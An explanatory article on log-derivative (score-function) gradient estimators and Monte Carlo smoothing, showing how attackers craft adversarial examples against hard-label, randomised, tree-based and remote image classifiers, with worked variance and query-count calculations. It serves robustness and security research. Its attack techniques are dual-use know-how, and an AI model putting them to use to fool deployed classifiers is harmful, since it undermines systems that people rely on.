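# Log-derivative (score-function) gradient estimators and Monte Carlo sampling in attacks on non-differentiable classifiers

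## Why do ordinary gradients fail against some classifiers?

The log-derivative estimator estimates the gradient of an average outcome from sampled outcomes alone. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and an optimiser uses it to decide which way to move each number. Researchers in several fields developed the method independently, as Schulman, Heess and colleagues note in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), so it is also called the score-function estimator, the likelihood-ratio estimator and REINFORCE. In machine-learning security, attackers use it against classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, when the usual gradient calculation gives no useful information.

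Such attacks look for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually within a set limit, so that a classifier gives a wrong output or one of the attacker's choosing. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a bagel that a neural network labels a piano after a change too slight for a person to notice. The attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any label except "bagel", and targeted, which is harder, if the label must be "piano". Adversarial examples are best known in neural networks, but logistic regression and tree-based models have them too.

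### One step of a gradient attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker first fixes a set $S$ of permitted perturbations. A common choice lets each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. For small colour photographs with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a typical limit is 0.031, or 8 steps out of 256. Other choices limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The attacker then searches $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises a loss $L(x+\delta, y)$, where $x$ is the original input and $y$ is its true class.

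The loss measures how badly the classifier is doing. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Another common loss, from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the value for the true class minus the highest value for any other class. The attacker reduces this margin until it falls below zero and the predicted label changes.

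Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs the loss in small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. For example, with a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 0.031 on its total change, a pixel that starts at 0.500 moves to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530 if its slope stays positive. A fourth step takes it to 0.540, and the projection returns it to 0.531. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. If the slope is exactly zero, the pixel stays where it is because zero has no sign.

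PGD works well when it has a gradient. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better solutions. Isolated better solutions may still exist, but the finding explains why PGD became a standard test of robustness and why losing the gradient is a serious setback for an attacker.

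Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the classifier's output back to its input. This requires the classifier's weights and an informative derivative at every operation along the way. Either requirement can fail without the other.

### Where the gradient goes missing

Many classifiers output a hard label, which is the single winning class without a confidence score. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives an example. If a model returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the picture changes those numbers a little, and the gradient shows which changes favour "cat". If it returns only "airplane", a tiny change almost always leaves the output the same. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except on the boundary between classes, where the output jumps and no derivative exists. The model would still classify the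 same images as cats, but the gradient no longer helps an attacker find them. This is called gradient masking.

Finite differences, which estimate a gradient by comparing outputs at two nearby inputs, also fail when the classifier returns only a label. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) show in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that computing the Carlini–Wagner loss from the label alone turns its continuous surface into flat regions separated by steps. Two nearby inputs usually lie in the same flat region, so the difference between their losses is also zero.

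*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a decision tree as a chain of threshold tests on single features. Each route through the tests ends in a leaf with a fixed output, so the tests divide the input space into boxes within which the output is constant. *Soft Learning* (2026) also classes random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers as piecewise constant, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A forest averages many trees, so its class scores (confidence values for each class) can be finely graded, but they still change only in jumps. An attacker who knows the full model still has no useful gradient, but can use other attacks, such as searching the tree for a nearby leaf with a different class. Finding the exact smallest perturbation for an ensemble of trees is NP-complete, according to *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020), so no known method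 does it efficiently in general.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) show in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* how misleading a zero gradient can be. They attacked XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, on a task of spotting phishing addresses, and averaged its accuracy over a range of perturbation limits. Average accuracy was 0.981 with no attack and 0.980 under ZOO, which estimates the gradient by finite differences. It fell to 0.362 under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. ZOO used more queries, with 980 at each limit for the 48 features, against 150 for Square Attack. In a separate test, raising the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 did not change the result. These are single runs on 300 examples, so chance could shift an accuracy by a few percentage points, but hardly by the sixty or so that separate the two attacks. On a second dataset, of network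 traffic, ZOO lowered accuracy from 0.974 to 0.886, while Square Attack lowered it to 0.299.

Some classifiers make random choices while computing their output. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) proposes a defence in which each layer of a neural network draws at random which of its activations, the intermediate numbers it passes on, to keep. The probability of drawing an activation is proportional to its absolute size, so activations of 3, 1 and 1 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on each draw. The layer draws several times, sets to zero any activation it never drew, and scales up the rest to compensate. A small change to the input changes the probabilities smoothly, but in any one run each activation is either kept or dropped. Backpropagation through that run treats the outcome as fixed, so the gradient it returns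 differs from run to run and leaves out the input's effect on the probabilities.

Preprocessing can remove the useful gradients from an otherwise smooth network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write many defences as $f(g(x))$, where a preprocessor $g$ cleans the input before it reaches an ordinary classifier $f$. Suppose $g$ rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Then 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, and the derivative of $g$ is zero between jumps. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f(g(x))$ is zero there too. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. Defences that make the input discrete have the same problem, and *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) attributes defences of this kind to Buckman's and Guo's teams.

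The classifier behind a remote service may be smooth, but an attacker without its weights can't differentiate it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that Google's Cloud Vision service chose among several thousand labels, with no published list, and returned at most ten per image, along with numbers whose meaning it didn't explain. Each time the attacker runs the classifier on a chosen input, that is a query, and queries take time and cost money. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) reported a limit of 1,800 requests a minute on the same service.

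The threat model defines what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights. A black-box attacker can only query the classifier, which returns class scores or, in the harder setting, only a hard label. For a classifier that makes random choices, Athalye and colleagues assume that the white-box attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draw. The threat model is separate from whether the classifier is differentiable. Even a white-box attacker has no gradient to use on a decision tree, whereas class scores are enough for a black-box attacker to approximate the gradient of a smooth network.

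### How averaging turns a step into a slope

An attack can get around a missing gradient by using the average loss over many random points instead of the loss at one point. An expectation is the average of a random quantity over all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a roll of a fair die, it is 3.5. When there are too many outcomes to list, the Monte Carlo method estimates the expectation by averaging a random sample of them. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) point out in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* that the function being averaged may be non-differentiable, or a black box that shows only its output.

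Variance and bias are the two kinds of error that matter for such estimates. Variance measures how much estimates scatter between repetitions, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For example, ten rolls of a fair die might average 3.1, and the next ten 4.0. Bias is the difference between the true value and the centre around which the estimates scatter. The average of the rolls has no bias because it scatters around the true mean of 3.5. Always guessing 3 has no variance but a bias of −0.5, which repetition doesn't reduce.

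A simple classifier might take a single number $x$ as input and output 0 ("airplane") when $x<0$ and 1 ("cat") when $x\ge 0$. Its graph is flat except for a jump at $x=0$. The gradient at $x=-1$ is therefore zero, and an attacker can't use it to find which direction leads to "cat".

An attacker can instead add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ to $x$ before each query and plot the share of "cat" answers. At $x=-3$, only about one noisy copy in 740 lands beyond the cliff at $x=0$. The share is 16% at $-1$, 50% at 0, and 84% at 1. The cliff has become a smooth S-shaped curve, and at $x=-1$ it has a slope of about 0.24 per unit towards "cat". The classifier has not changed, but the share rises smoothly because more noisy copies land beyond the cliff as $x$ increases.

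Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use this step function in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* to show what goes wrong when one differentiates before averaging. Every noisy copy lands on one flat part of the step or the other, where the slope is zero, so the average slope is zero on every repetition. An attacker who judged the estimate by its variance would think it perfect, even though it is wrong. An estimator built from the function's outputs instead of its slopes is correct on average.

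The smoothing does not depend on this particular step. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, write the average of a function over random noise in two equal ways. With $h$ for the function, $w$ for the noise and $\rho$ for the noise density:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}\big[h(x+w)\big] = \int \rho(v-x)\,h(v)\,dv$$

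The left side has $x$ inside $h$, which may be full of jumps, but the substitution $v = x+w$ leaves $x$ only in the noise density on the right. If the density varies smoothly, so does the average, provided that the integrals are finite. Uniform noise between $-1$ and $1$ is unsuitable because it would turn the step into a straight ramp with a corner at each end, where the derivative does not exist. Beyond the ramp, the function would still be flat.

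The gradient of the smoothed objective differs from that of the original function. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) treats this difference as bias. That is reasonable for a smooth loss, where one would choose a small $\sigma$ to reduce it. With a hard label, however, the original gradient is zero, so the difference contains all the information the attacker can use. $\sigma$ must then be large enough that some samples differ in loss, but small enough to preserve the shape of the boundary. The attacker still has to test the final candidate, because the average loss describes an input's neighbourhood, and an input with a high average may not be adversarial itself.

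### Whose randomness it is

In the cliff example the attacker supplied the noise. In stochastic activation pruning the classifier does. This difference decides what an attacker must know, and the two cases call for different averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[L(x,z)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q_\theta}\big[L(x')\big]$$

Some classifiers make an internal random choice $z$ with probabilities $p(z\mid x)$ that depend on the input. Changing $x$ can alter both the loss for a given choice and how often the classifier makes that choice. To account for the second effect, the attacker needs to know which choice occurred and how its probability responds to the input, which usually requires white-box access. Dhillon and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who averages gradients over sampled prunings, which accounts only for the first effect. If the probabilities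 do not depend on the input, as in dropout, which drops every activation with the same fixed probability, there is no second effect, and averaging ordinary gradients is enough as long as the rest of the classifier is differentiable.

On the right, the attacker draws whole candidate inputs $x'$ from a search distribution $q_\theta$, for instance a Gaussian whose mean $\theta$ the attacker can move. The attacker chose this distribution and knows it completely. The attacker needs only the classifier's output for each candidate, so the classifier can be a neural network, a forest or a remote service. The log-derivative estimator applies to both averages. If an attacker queries a randomised classifier, both kinds of randomness are present, and the estimate is noisier but still correct for the average over both.

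"Score" has two meanings in this literature. Schulman and colleagues took the name "score function" from statistics, where it means the gradient of a log-probability with respect to a parameter. In what Chen and colleagues call a "score-based attack", the scores are the class probabilities that a classifier returns. ZOO is a score-based attack that doesn't use a score function, and an attack that receives only hard labels can still be built around one.

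## How does the log-derivative trick get a gradient from samples?

A smoothed objective has a gradient, but the attacker still has to compute it. Monte Carlo sampling can estimate any average, but the gradient of an average is not itself an average when the adjustable number is part of the probability distribution. The log-derivative trick uses a little algebra to rewrite the gradient as an average, which the attacker can then estimate from samples.

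Let $\theta$ be what the attacker can adjust. If the classifier makes a random choice, $\theta$ is the input $x$. If the attacker draws candidate inputs from a search distribution, $\theta$ is the mean of that distribution. Let $z$ be the sampled outcome, $p_\theta(z)$ its probability and $L(z)$ its loss.

### From a sum of slopes to an average

When the possible outcomes form a list, the expected loss is

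$$F(\theta) = \sum_z p_\theta(z)\,L(z)$$

Only the probabilities contain $\theta$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \sum_z L(z)\,\nabla p_\theta(z)$$

Blondel and Roulet (2024) point out in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* that this sum is not an expectation, so sampling cannot estimate it directly. The slopes $\nabla p_\theta(z)$ are not probabilities, because some are negative and they add up to zero. An attacker could add up the terms for every outcome, but a network with 100 on–off choices has about $10^{30}$ outcomes.

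The derivative of a logarithm gives a way out. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(z) = \frac{\nabla p_\theta(z)}{p_\theta(z)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla p_\theta(z) = p_\theta(z)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(z)$$

Substituting this into the gradient puts the probability back as a weight:

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \sum_z p_\theta(z)\,L(z)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

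The attacker can now draw $N$ outcomes from $p_\theta$, multiply the loss of each by the gradient of its log-probability, and take the average:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z_i)$$

Dividing by $p_\theta(z)$ corrects for how often each outcome appears in the sample by giving rarer outcomes more weight each time they appear.

For continuous outcomes, a density replaces the probability and an integral replaces the sum:

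$$\nabla\!\int p_\theta(z)L(z)\,dz = \int L(z)\,\nabla p_\theta(z)\,dz = \int p_\theta(z)\,L(z)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z)\,dz$$

The factor $\nabla\log p_\theta(z)$ is the score function, and its mean is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(z)\big] = \sum_z p_\theta(z)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(z)}{p_\theta(z)} = \nabla\sum_z p_\theta(z) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so a change in $\theta$ that makes some outcomes more likely must make others less likely. Adding a constant to every loss therefore leaves the mean of the gradient estimate unchanged, which is why baselines are allowed. Mohamed and colleagues also note that the gradient equals the covariance between the loss and the score function. The gradient is positive when the outcomes that become more likely as $\theta$ rises tend to have high losses.

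### A gate that opens at random

Suppose a classifier contains a gate that opens with probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. Backpropagation through a single run gives a gradient of zero, because the loss is constant once the gate's state has been sampled.

The log-derivative estimator multiplies each sample's loss by the slope of its log-probability. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $1-p$ for an open gate, from $\log p$, and $-p$ for a shut gate, from $\log(1-p)$. At $x=0$ the gate opens half the time, so an open gate contributes $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, a shut gate contributes $0 \times (-0.5) = 0$, and the average is 0.25. This matches the exact gradient, since the expected loss is $p$ and its slope is $p(1-p) = 0.25$.

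If the losses were 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, the contributions would be 5.5 and $-5$. They would still average to 0.25 because the score function has zero mean, but each sample would differ from the true gradient by 5.25 instead of 0.25.

The same method works for several gates. If they open independently, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The score function for the whole set is then the sum of the individual score functions. Blondel and Roulet apply the same step to language models, where the probability of each word depends on the words before it.

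In many networks the input also affects the loss directly, whatever the gate does. The product rule then adds an ordinary gradient:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x L(x,z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(x,z)\,\nabla_x\log p(z\mid x)\big]$$

For example, if the loss for an open gate is $1+x$ instead of 1, the ordinary gradient at $x=0$ averages 0.5 and the log-derivative term averages 0.25, for a total of 0.75. An attacker who averages only the backpropagated gradients, as Dhillon and colleagues did when testing stochastic activation pruning, would get 0.5.

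### Where the method came from

Mohamed and colleagues trace the estimator to several groups in the 1960s, including work by Miller on the design of stable nuclear reactors and by Rubinstein on Monte Carlo optimisation. Much of the later development came from operations research, where engineers simulate systems too complicated to solve on paper. Glynn (1987), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, starts from a queue whose designer wants the service rate that minimises running cost. Glynn (1990), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems*, uses the example of a computer that sends each job to one of two devices of different speeds, with an adjustable fraction going to the first. As with the gate, each choice is discrete, but the average time jobs spend in the system can vary smoothly with the fraction. Kleijnen and Rubinstein (1996), in *Optimization and Sensitivity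 Analysis of Computer Simulation Models*, surveyed the method for such systems under the name "score function".

Glynn's name for it comes from a different derivation. Draw all samples at a fixed reference value $\theta_0$, and correct for the mismatch by weighting each loss with a likelihood ratio:

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\theta_0}}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(z)}{p_{\theta_0}(z)}\,L(z)\right]$$

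Now $\theta$ appears only in the ratio, so one can differentiate inside the average. At $\theta=\theta_0$ the ratio is 1 and its gradient is the score function, which gives the same estimator as before. Glynn recommended drawing the samples at the $\theta$ where one wants the gradient. If $\theta_0$ is any other value, the variance of the ratio generally grows exponentially with the number of random steps in the simulation.

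*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) brought the estimator to neural networks. Williams studied networks of random units, including gates like the one above, that all receive the same reward after each trial. Each unit adjusts its own weights using the reward and its own score function, without information about how the other units are connected. Williams proved that these adjustments follow the gradient of the expected reward on average. He named the method REINFORCE after the form of its update, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", where the characteristic eligibility is the score function. The method was generally very slow in his simulations, even when it succeeded.

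### What the derivation assumes

An attacker must be able to sample from $p_\theta$ and differentiate its log-probability with respect to $\theta$. The loss need not be differentiable, because the formula uses only its value at each sample.

The derivation also moves a gradient inside a sum or an integral. This is always valid for a finite sum of differentiable terms. For integrals, Mohamed and colleagues list sufficient conditions: the density must be continuously differentiable in $\theta$, its product with the loss must be integrable and differentiable in $\theta$, and one integrable function must bound the size of $L(z)\nabla p_\theta(z)$ for every $\theta$. Gaussian noise with a loss of 0 or 1 meets these conditions, at least for $\theta$ near the current point, which is all a derivative requires. A loss that grows very quickly may not meet them. For instance, $e^{u^2}$ has no finite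 average under Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$.

The support, which is the set of outcomes that can occur, must not change with $\theta$. Mohamed and colleagues show why with a number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, where the loss is $u$ itself. The average loss is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $1/2$. The density is $1/\theta$, so the score function is $-1/\theta$ for every sample and the estimator averages $-1/2$, which has the wrong sign. Raising $\theta$ by a small amount $h$ adds a strip of width $h$ at the top of the range. The density there is about $1/\theta$ and the loss about $\theta$, so the strip adds about $h$ to the average loss. This contributes 1 to the gradient, exactly the difference between the true value and the estimate, but the estimator misses it because no sample drawn between 0 and $\theta$ can land in the strip.

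The same failure would affect an attacker who added uniform noise to an input. If the noise is between $-1$ and 1, smoothing the earlier step classifier, which switches from "airplane" to "cat" at zero, gives a slope of $1/2$ for inputs between $-1$ and 1. But the noise density is flat, so the score function is zero for every sample, and so is the estimate. The estimate misses the slope because the slope comes entirely from the edges of the noise range, which move with the input. Gaussian noise avoids the problem because it can reach any point, wherever its mean is.

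### Gaussian noise and Stein's lemma

For Gaussian noise around an input $x$, the log-density of a candidate $u$ is $-(u-x)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is $(u-x)/\sigma^2$. Writing the candidate as $u = x+\sigma z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, reduces the score function to $z/\sigma$, and the gradient of the smoothed objective becomes

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma z)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma z)\,z\big]$$

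The attacker queries the classifier at many noisy copies of the input, multiplies each loss by the noise $z$ used to make that copy, and averages the products. For an image, $z$ has one entry for each pixel value, so each query contributes to the estimated slope for every pixel, although the error grows with the number of pixels.

Blondel and Roulet identify this formula as Stein's lemma. Textbooks often write the lemma for a differentiable function $h$ of standard Gaussian noise:

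$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(z)\,z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h'(z)\big]$$

The Gaussian density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(z) = -z\varphi(z)$, so integration by parts moves the derivative from $\varphi$ onto $h$ and shows that the average of $z\,h(z)$ equals the average of $h'(z)$, provided that $h(z)\varphi(z)$ vanishes in both tails. The average of $z\,h(z)$ still makes sense when $h$ has no derivative, and an attacker can compute it from queries.

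At $x=-1$ with $\sigma=1$, the step classifier returns "cat" only if $z\ge 1$, which happens for about 16% of samples. Each of those contributes its value of $z$, and every other sample contributes zero. If an attacker draws ten samples and two of them cross the step, with $z=1.2$ and $z=1.7$, the estimate is $2.9/10 = 0.29$. The exact gradient is

$$\int_1^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \varphi(1) \approx 0.242$$

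This matches the slope of the S-shaped curve that the smoothing produces. The mean of the squared contributions is $\varphi(1)$ plus the 0.159 chance of crossing, or 0.401. Subtracting $0.242^2$ leaves a variance of 0.342, so one sample has a standard deviation of 0.585, more than twice the gradient. Averaging 100 samples divides this by 10, giving a typical error of about 0.06, which is small enough for the attacker to tell which direction to move.

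Evolution strategies use the same formula. These optimisation methods sample candidates around a centre and move the centre towards the better ones. A well-known attack on classifiers that return class scores uses one variant, natural evolution strategies (NES), to estimate the gradient.

An optimiser can also adjust $\sigma$, using the derivative of the log-density with respect to $\sigma$. In Williams's version, a better-than-usual sample decreases $\sigma$ if it lies within one standard deviation of the centre and increases it if it lies further out. In simulations with non-negative rewards and no baseline, $\sigma$ could shrink to zero before the centre reached any local maximum of the reward, a problem that holding $\sigma$ fixed avoids.

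### Why differentiating through the noise returns zero

If the loss has a derivative, the attacker can instead differentiate $L(x+\sigma z)$ with the noise $z$ held fixed and average the results. This is the pathwise estimator, or reparameterization, which Williams described in the same paper for Gaussian units. It can be much less noisy than the log-derivative estimator. For the loss $L(u)=u$ at $x=-1$ and $\sigma=1$, the pathwise estimator gives the correct slope of 1 on every sample. The log-derivative estimator gives $z^2 - z$, which averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 1.73.

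On the step, however, the pathwise estimator returns zero on every sample, the failure that Suh and colleagues used the step to illustrate. The estimator fails because it moves the derivative inside the average. Blondel and Roulet explain that this can fail unless the loss is absolutely continuous, which means that adding up its slopes recovers its total rise. The ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs and equal to its input otherwise, meets this condition despite its corner at zero, and its slopes at the noisy points around $x=-1$ correctly average 0.159. The step does not meet it, because it rises by 1 without having a positive slope anywhere. Integrating by parts across the jump adds a term equal to the height of the jump times the noise density at that point. Here that term is $1\times 0.242$, which is the whole gradient.

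Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the pathwise estimator correct again, but very noisy. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01. The slope on the ramp is 100, and about one sample in 415 lands there. The average is still about 0.24, but the standard deviation of one sample is 4.9, over eight times that of the log-derivative estimator, which behaves almost the same on the ramp as on the step. Narrowing the ramp further makes the nonzero samples rarer and larger, and at zero width there are none.

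### Which function the gradient belongs to

The log-derivative estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the average loss. When the classifier supplies the randomness, as with the gate, that average describes the classifier's actual behavior, so there is no bias to correct. When the attacker supplies the noise, the estimate is unbiased for the smoothed function but biased for the original one, as Blondel and Roulet note. For the smooth loss $u^3$, the smoothed gradient exceeds the original by exactly $3\sigma^2$, or 0.03 when $\sigma=0.1$. Taking more samples does not close this gap, because the estimate converges to the smoothed gradient.

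With a hard label, the gap can send an attacker in the wrong direction. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" between 0.3 and 0.4 and everywhere below $-1$. An attacker at $x=0$ who may move by at most 0.5 must move right to get the label "cat". With $\sigma=1$, the strip adds 0.013 to the smoothed gradient, but the large region on the left subtracts 0.242, so even a perfect estimate points left. With $\sigma=0.1$, samples almost never land in the left region, and the gradient points right, at 0.043. But only about one query in 760 lands in the strip, so most small batches of queries would give an estimate of exactly zero.

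The next step of the attack can also introduce bias. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and the sign of an unbiased gradient estimate can be a biased estimate of the true sign. In the step example at $x=-1$, there is about an 18% chance that none of ten samples crosses the step. The estimate is then zero and the input does not move. The average sign is therefore about 0.82, although the sign of the true smoothed gradient is 1.

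## How many samples does the estimate need?

At $x=-1$, a hundred samples were enough to show the attacker which direction led toward "cat", because a single number can only go up or down. An image has thousands of pixel values, each with its own slope, and every sample adds noise to the estimates of all of them. The number of samples needed for a usable estimate therefore depends mainly on the number of input values, $d$.

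For a single adjustable number, Mohamed and colleagues give the variance of one sample as the mean square of loss times score function, minus the square of the true gradient. Adding this up over all $d$ entries and averaging $N$ independent samples gives the expected squared distance between the estimate $\hat g$ and the true gradient $g$ of the smoothed objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L^2\,\|s\|^2\big]-\|g\|^2\Big)$$

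Here $s$ is the score function, the left side is the noise energy, and $\|g\|^2$ is the signal energy. When the two energies are equal, the estimate typically points about 45 degrees away from the true gradient. The error falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

### A hard label at a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat, the input lies exactly on it, and the loss is 1 on the adversarial side and 0 on the other. The attacker adds Gaussian noise $\sigma z$. Only $z_1$, the part of $z$ perpendicular to the boundary, affects the label. The true gradient is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, with length

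$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_0^\infty z_1\,\varphi(z_1)\,dz_1=\frac{\varphi(0)}{\sigma}=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

and the signal energy is $1/(2\pi\sigma^2)$. Half the samples land on the adversarial side, and each of those contributes the whole vector $z/\sigma$, whose squared length averages $d/\sigma^2$. The noise energy is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\right)$$

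This equals the signal energy when $N=\pi d-1$. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, so one estimate at 45 degrees to the true gradient takes about 9,650 queries. This figure is calculated for an idealised boundary and is not a published measurement. Subtracting a baseline of one half from the loss would halve the number of queries.

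Sigma has cancelled out, because less noise raises the signal and the error by the same factor. It matters again once the input lies away from the boundary. At a distance of $a$ standard deviations on the wrong side for the attacker, a share $p$ of the samples succeeds, and the count becomes roughly $p\,d/\varphi(a)^2$. The same calculation for a CIFAR-10 image gives:

| Distance to the boundary, in standard deviations | Share of samples that succeed | Samples for equal signal and noise |
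|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9,650 |
| 1 | 16% | 8,330 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 24,000 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 212,000 |

The slight dip at one standard deviation occurs because failures add no noise when their loss is zero. The dip disappears if the attacker subtracts the average loss as a baseline.

With $N$ samples and a $d$-dimensional input on the boundary, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $N/(N+\pi d)$. For a CIFAR-10 image, 128 samples give a cosine of about 0.11, where 1 would be perfect alignment. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports a result consistent with this for smoothed classifiers, which average their output over many noisy copies of the input. A gradient-free estimator produced a weaker attack than one that differentiates through the network. The paper suggests high variance as the reason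 but does not test this.

The estimate loses little accuracy when each measurement is reduced to a yes or no. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) analyses Sign-OPT, a hard-label attack that measures only whether each of $q$ perpendicular directions brings the boundary closer or pushes it away. The cosine between its estimate and the true gradient is the sum of the absolute projections of the normalised gradient onto those directions, divided by $\sqrt q$. In high dimensions this averages about $\sqrt{2q/(\pi d)}$, which is about 80% of the $\sqrt{q/d}$ that exact slopes along the same directions would give.

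### When success is rare

If one sample in a thousand succeeds, the probability that 100 samples all fail is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, and when they all fail the estimate is exactly zero. The attacker needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The estimator is still unbiased, because its occasional large values balance the zeros. In one dimension, a success rate of 0.001 corresponds to a step 3.09 standard deviations away. With $\sigma=1$, the true gradient is 0.0034. A batch of 100 with a single success gives an estimate of about 0.034, ten times the true value, but most batches have no successes and give zero. The sample variance of those batches is also zero, so an attacker who used it to judge the error would conclude that the gradient was exactly zero.

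For a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, the estimate needs $\pi d$ samples at the boundary and about $88d$ where the success rate is 0.001, which is about 270,000 samples for a CIFAR-10 image. Success is 500 times rarer there, but the number of samples rises only 28-fold because noise that reaches a distant boundary points more directly at it. An attacker can avoid most of this increase by starting near the boundary, which is why the label-only attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* starts from an image that already has the target label.

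### A smooth loss and a cosine of 0.01

If the classifier returns class scores, the loss near the input is approximately a straight slope, $L(x+\sigma z)\approx L(x)+\sigma\,g\cdot z$. Putting this into the variance formula gives a noise energy for one sample of about

$$\frac{L(x)^2\,d}{\sigma^2}+(d+1)\,\|g\|^2$$

The first term comes from the value of the loss, which carries no information about direction. With a loss of 2.3, a gradient of length 1 and $\sigma=0.001$, it is over five million times the second term. Attackers remove it by using differences between queries, for example by querying the antithetic pair $x+\sigma z$ and $x-\sigma z$ and subtracting one loss from the other. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) bases its analysis on differences for the same reason. An estimate built from differences has the same mean as one built from single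 loss values, but its size stays bounded as the noise shrinks.

Each pair then measures the slope $g\cdot z$ along one random direction, and the estimate is the average of $(g\cdot z)\,z$ over $N$ pairs. Lin, Song and Xu (2025), in *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove that the mean squared error of this average is $\frac{d+1}{N}\|g\|^2$ in the limit of small noise. The estimate's total energy is therefore $\|g\|^2(N+d+1)/N$, and a short calculation gives

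$$\cos^2\approx\frac{N}{N+d+1}$$

The NES attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used $299\times299$ colour images, each with 268,203 values. It made 50 queries per estimate, in 25 pairs. For these numbers the formula gives a cosine of 0.0097, so the estimate is 89.4 degrees from the true gradient, barely better than a random direction.

Combining the same 25 measurements more cleverly would hardly help, since they provide only 25 numbers about a vector with 268,203 unknown entries. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, prove that the NES estimate is nearly as well aligned with the gradient as the least-squares estimate, which is the shortest vector that fits all the measurements. Least squares is the best choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Measuring each entry separately by finite differences would recover the full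 gradient, but would take 268,204 queries for a single step.

### Why such poor steps can still succeed

An attacker does not need an accurate gradient. Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images, set a randomly chosen 20% of the gradient's signs correctly, and set the rest at random, so about 60% of the signs were correct. After one step of 0.05 per pixel, the classifier mislabeled more than 60% of the images.

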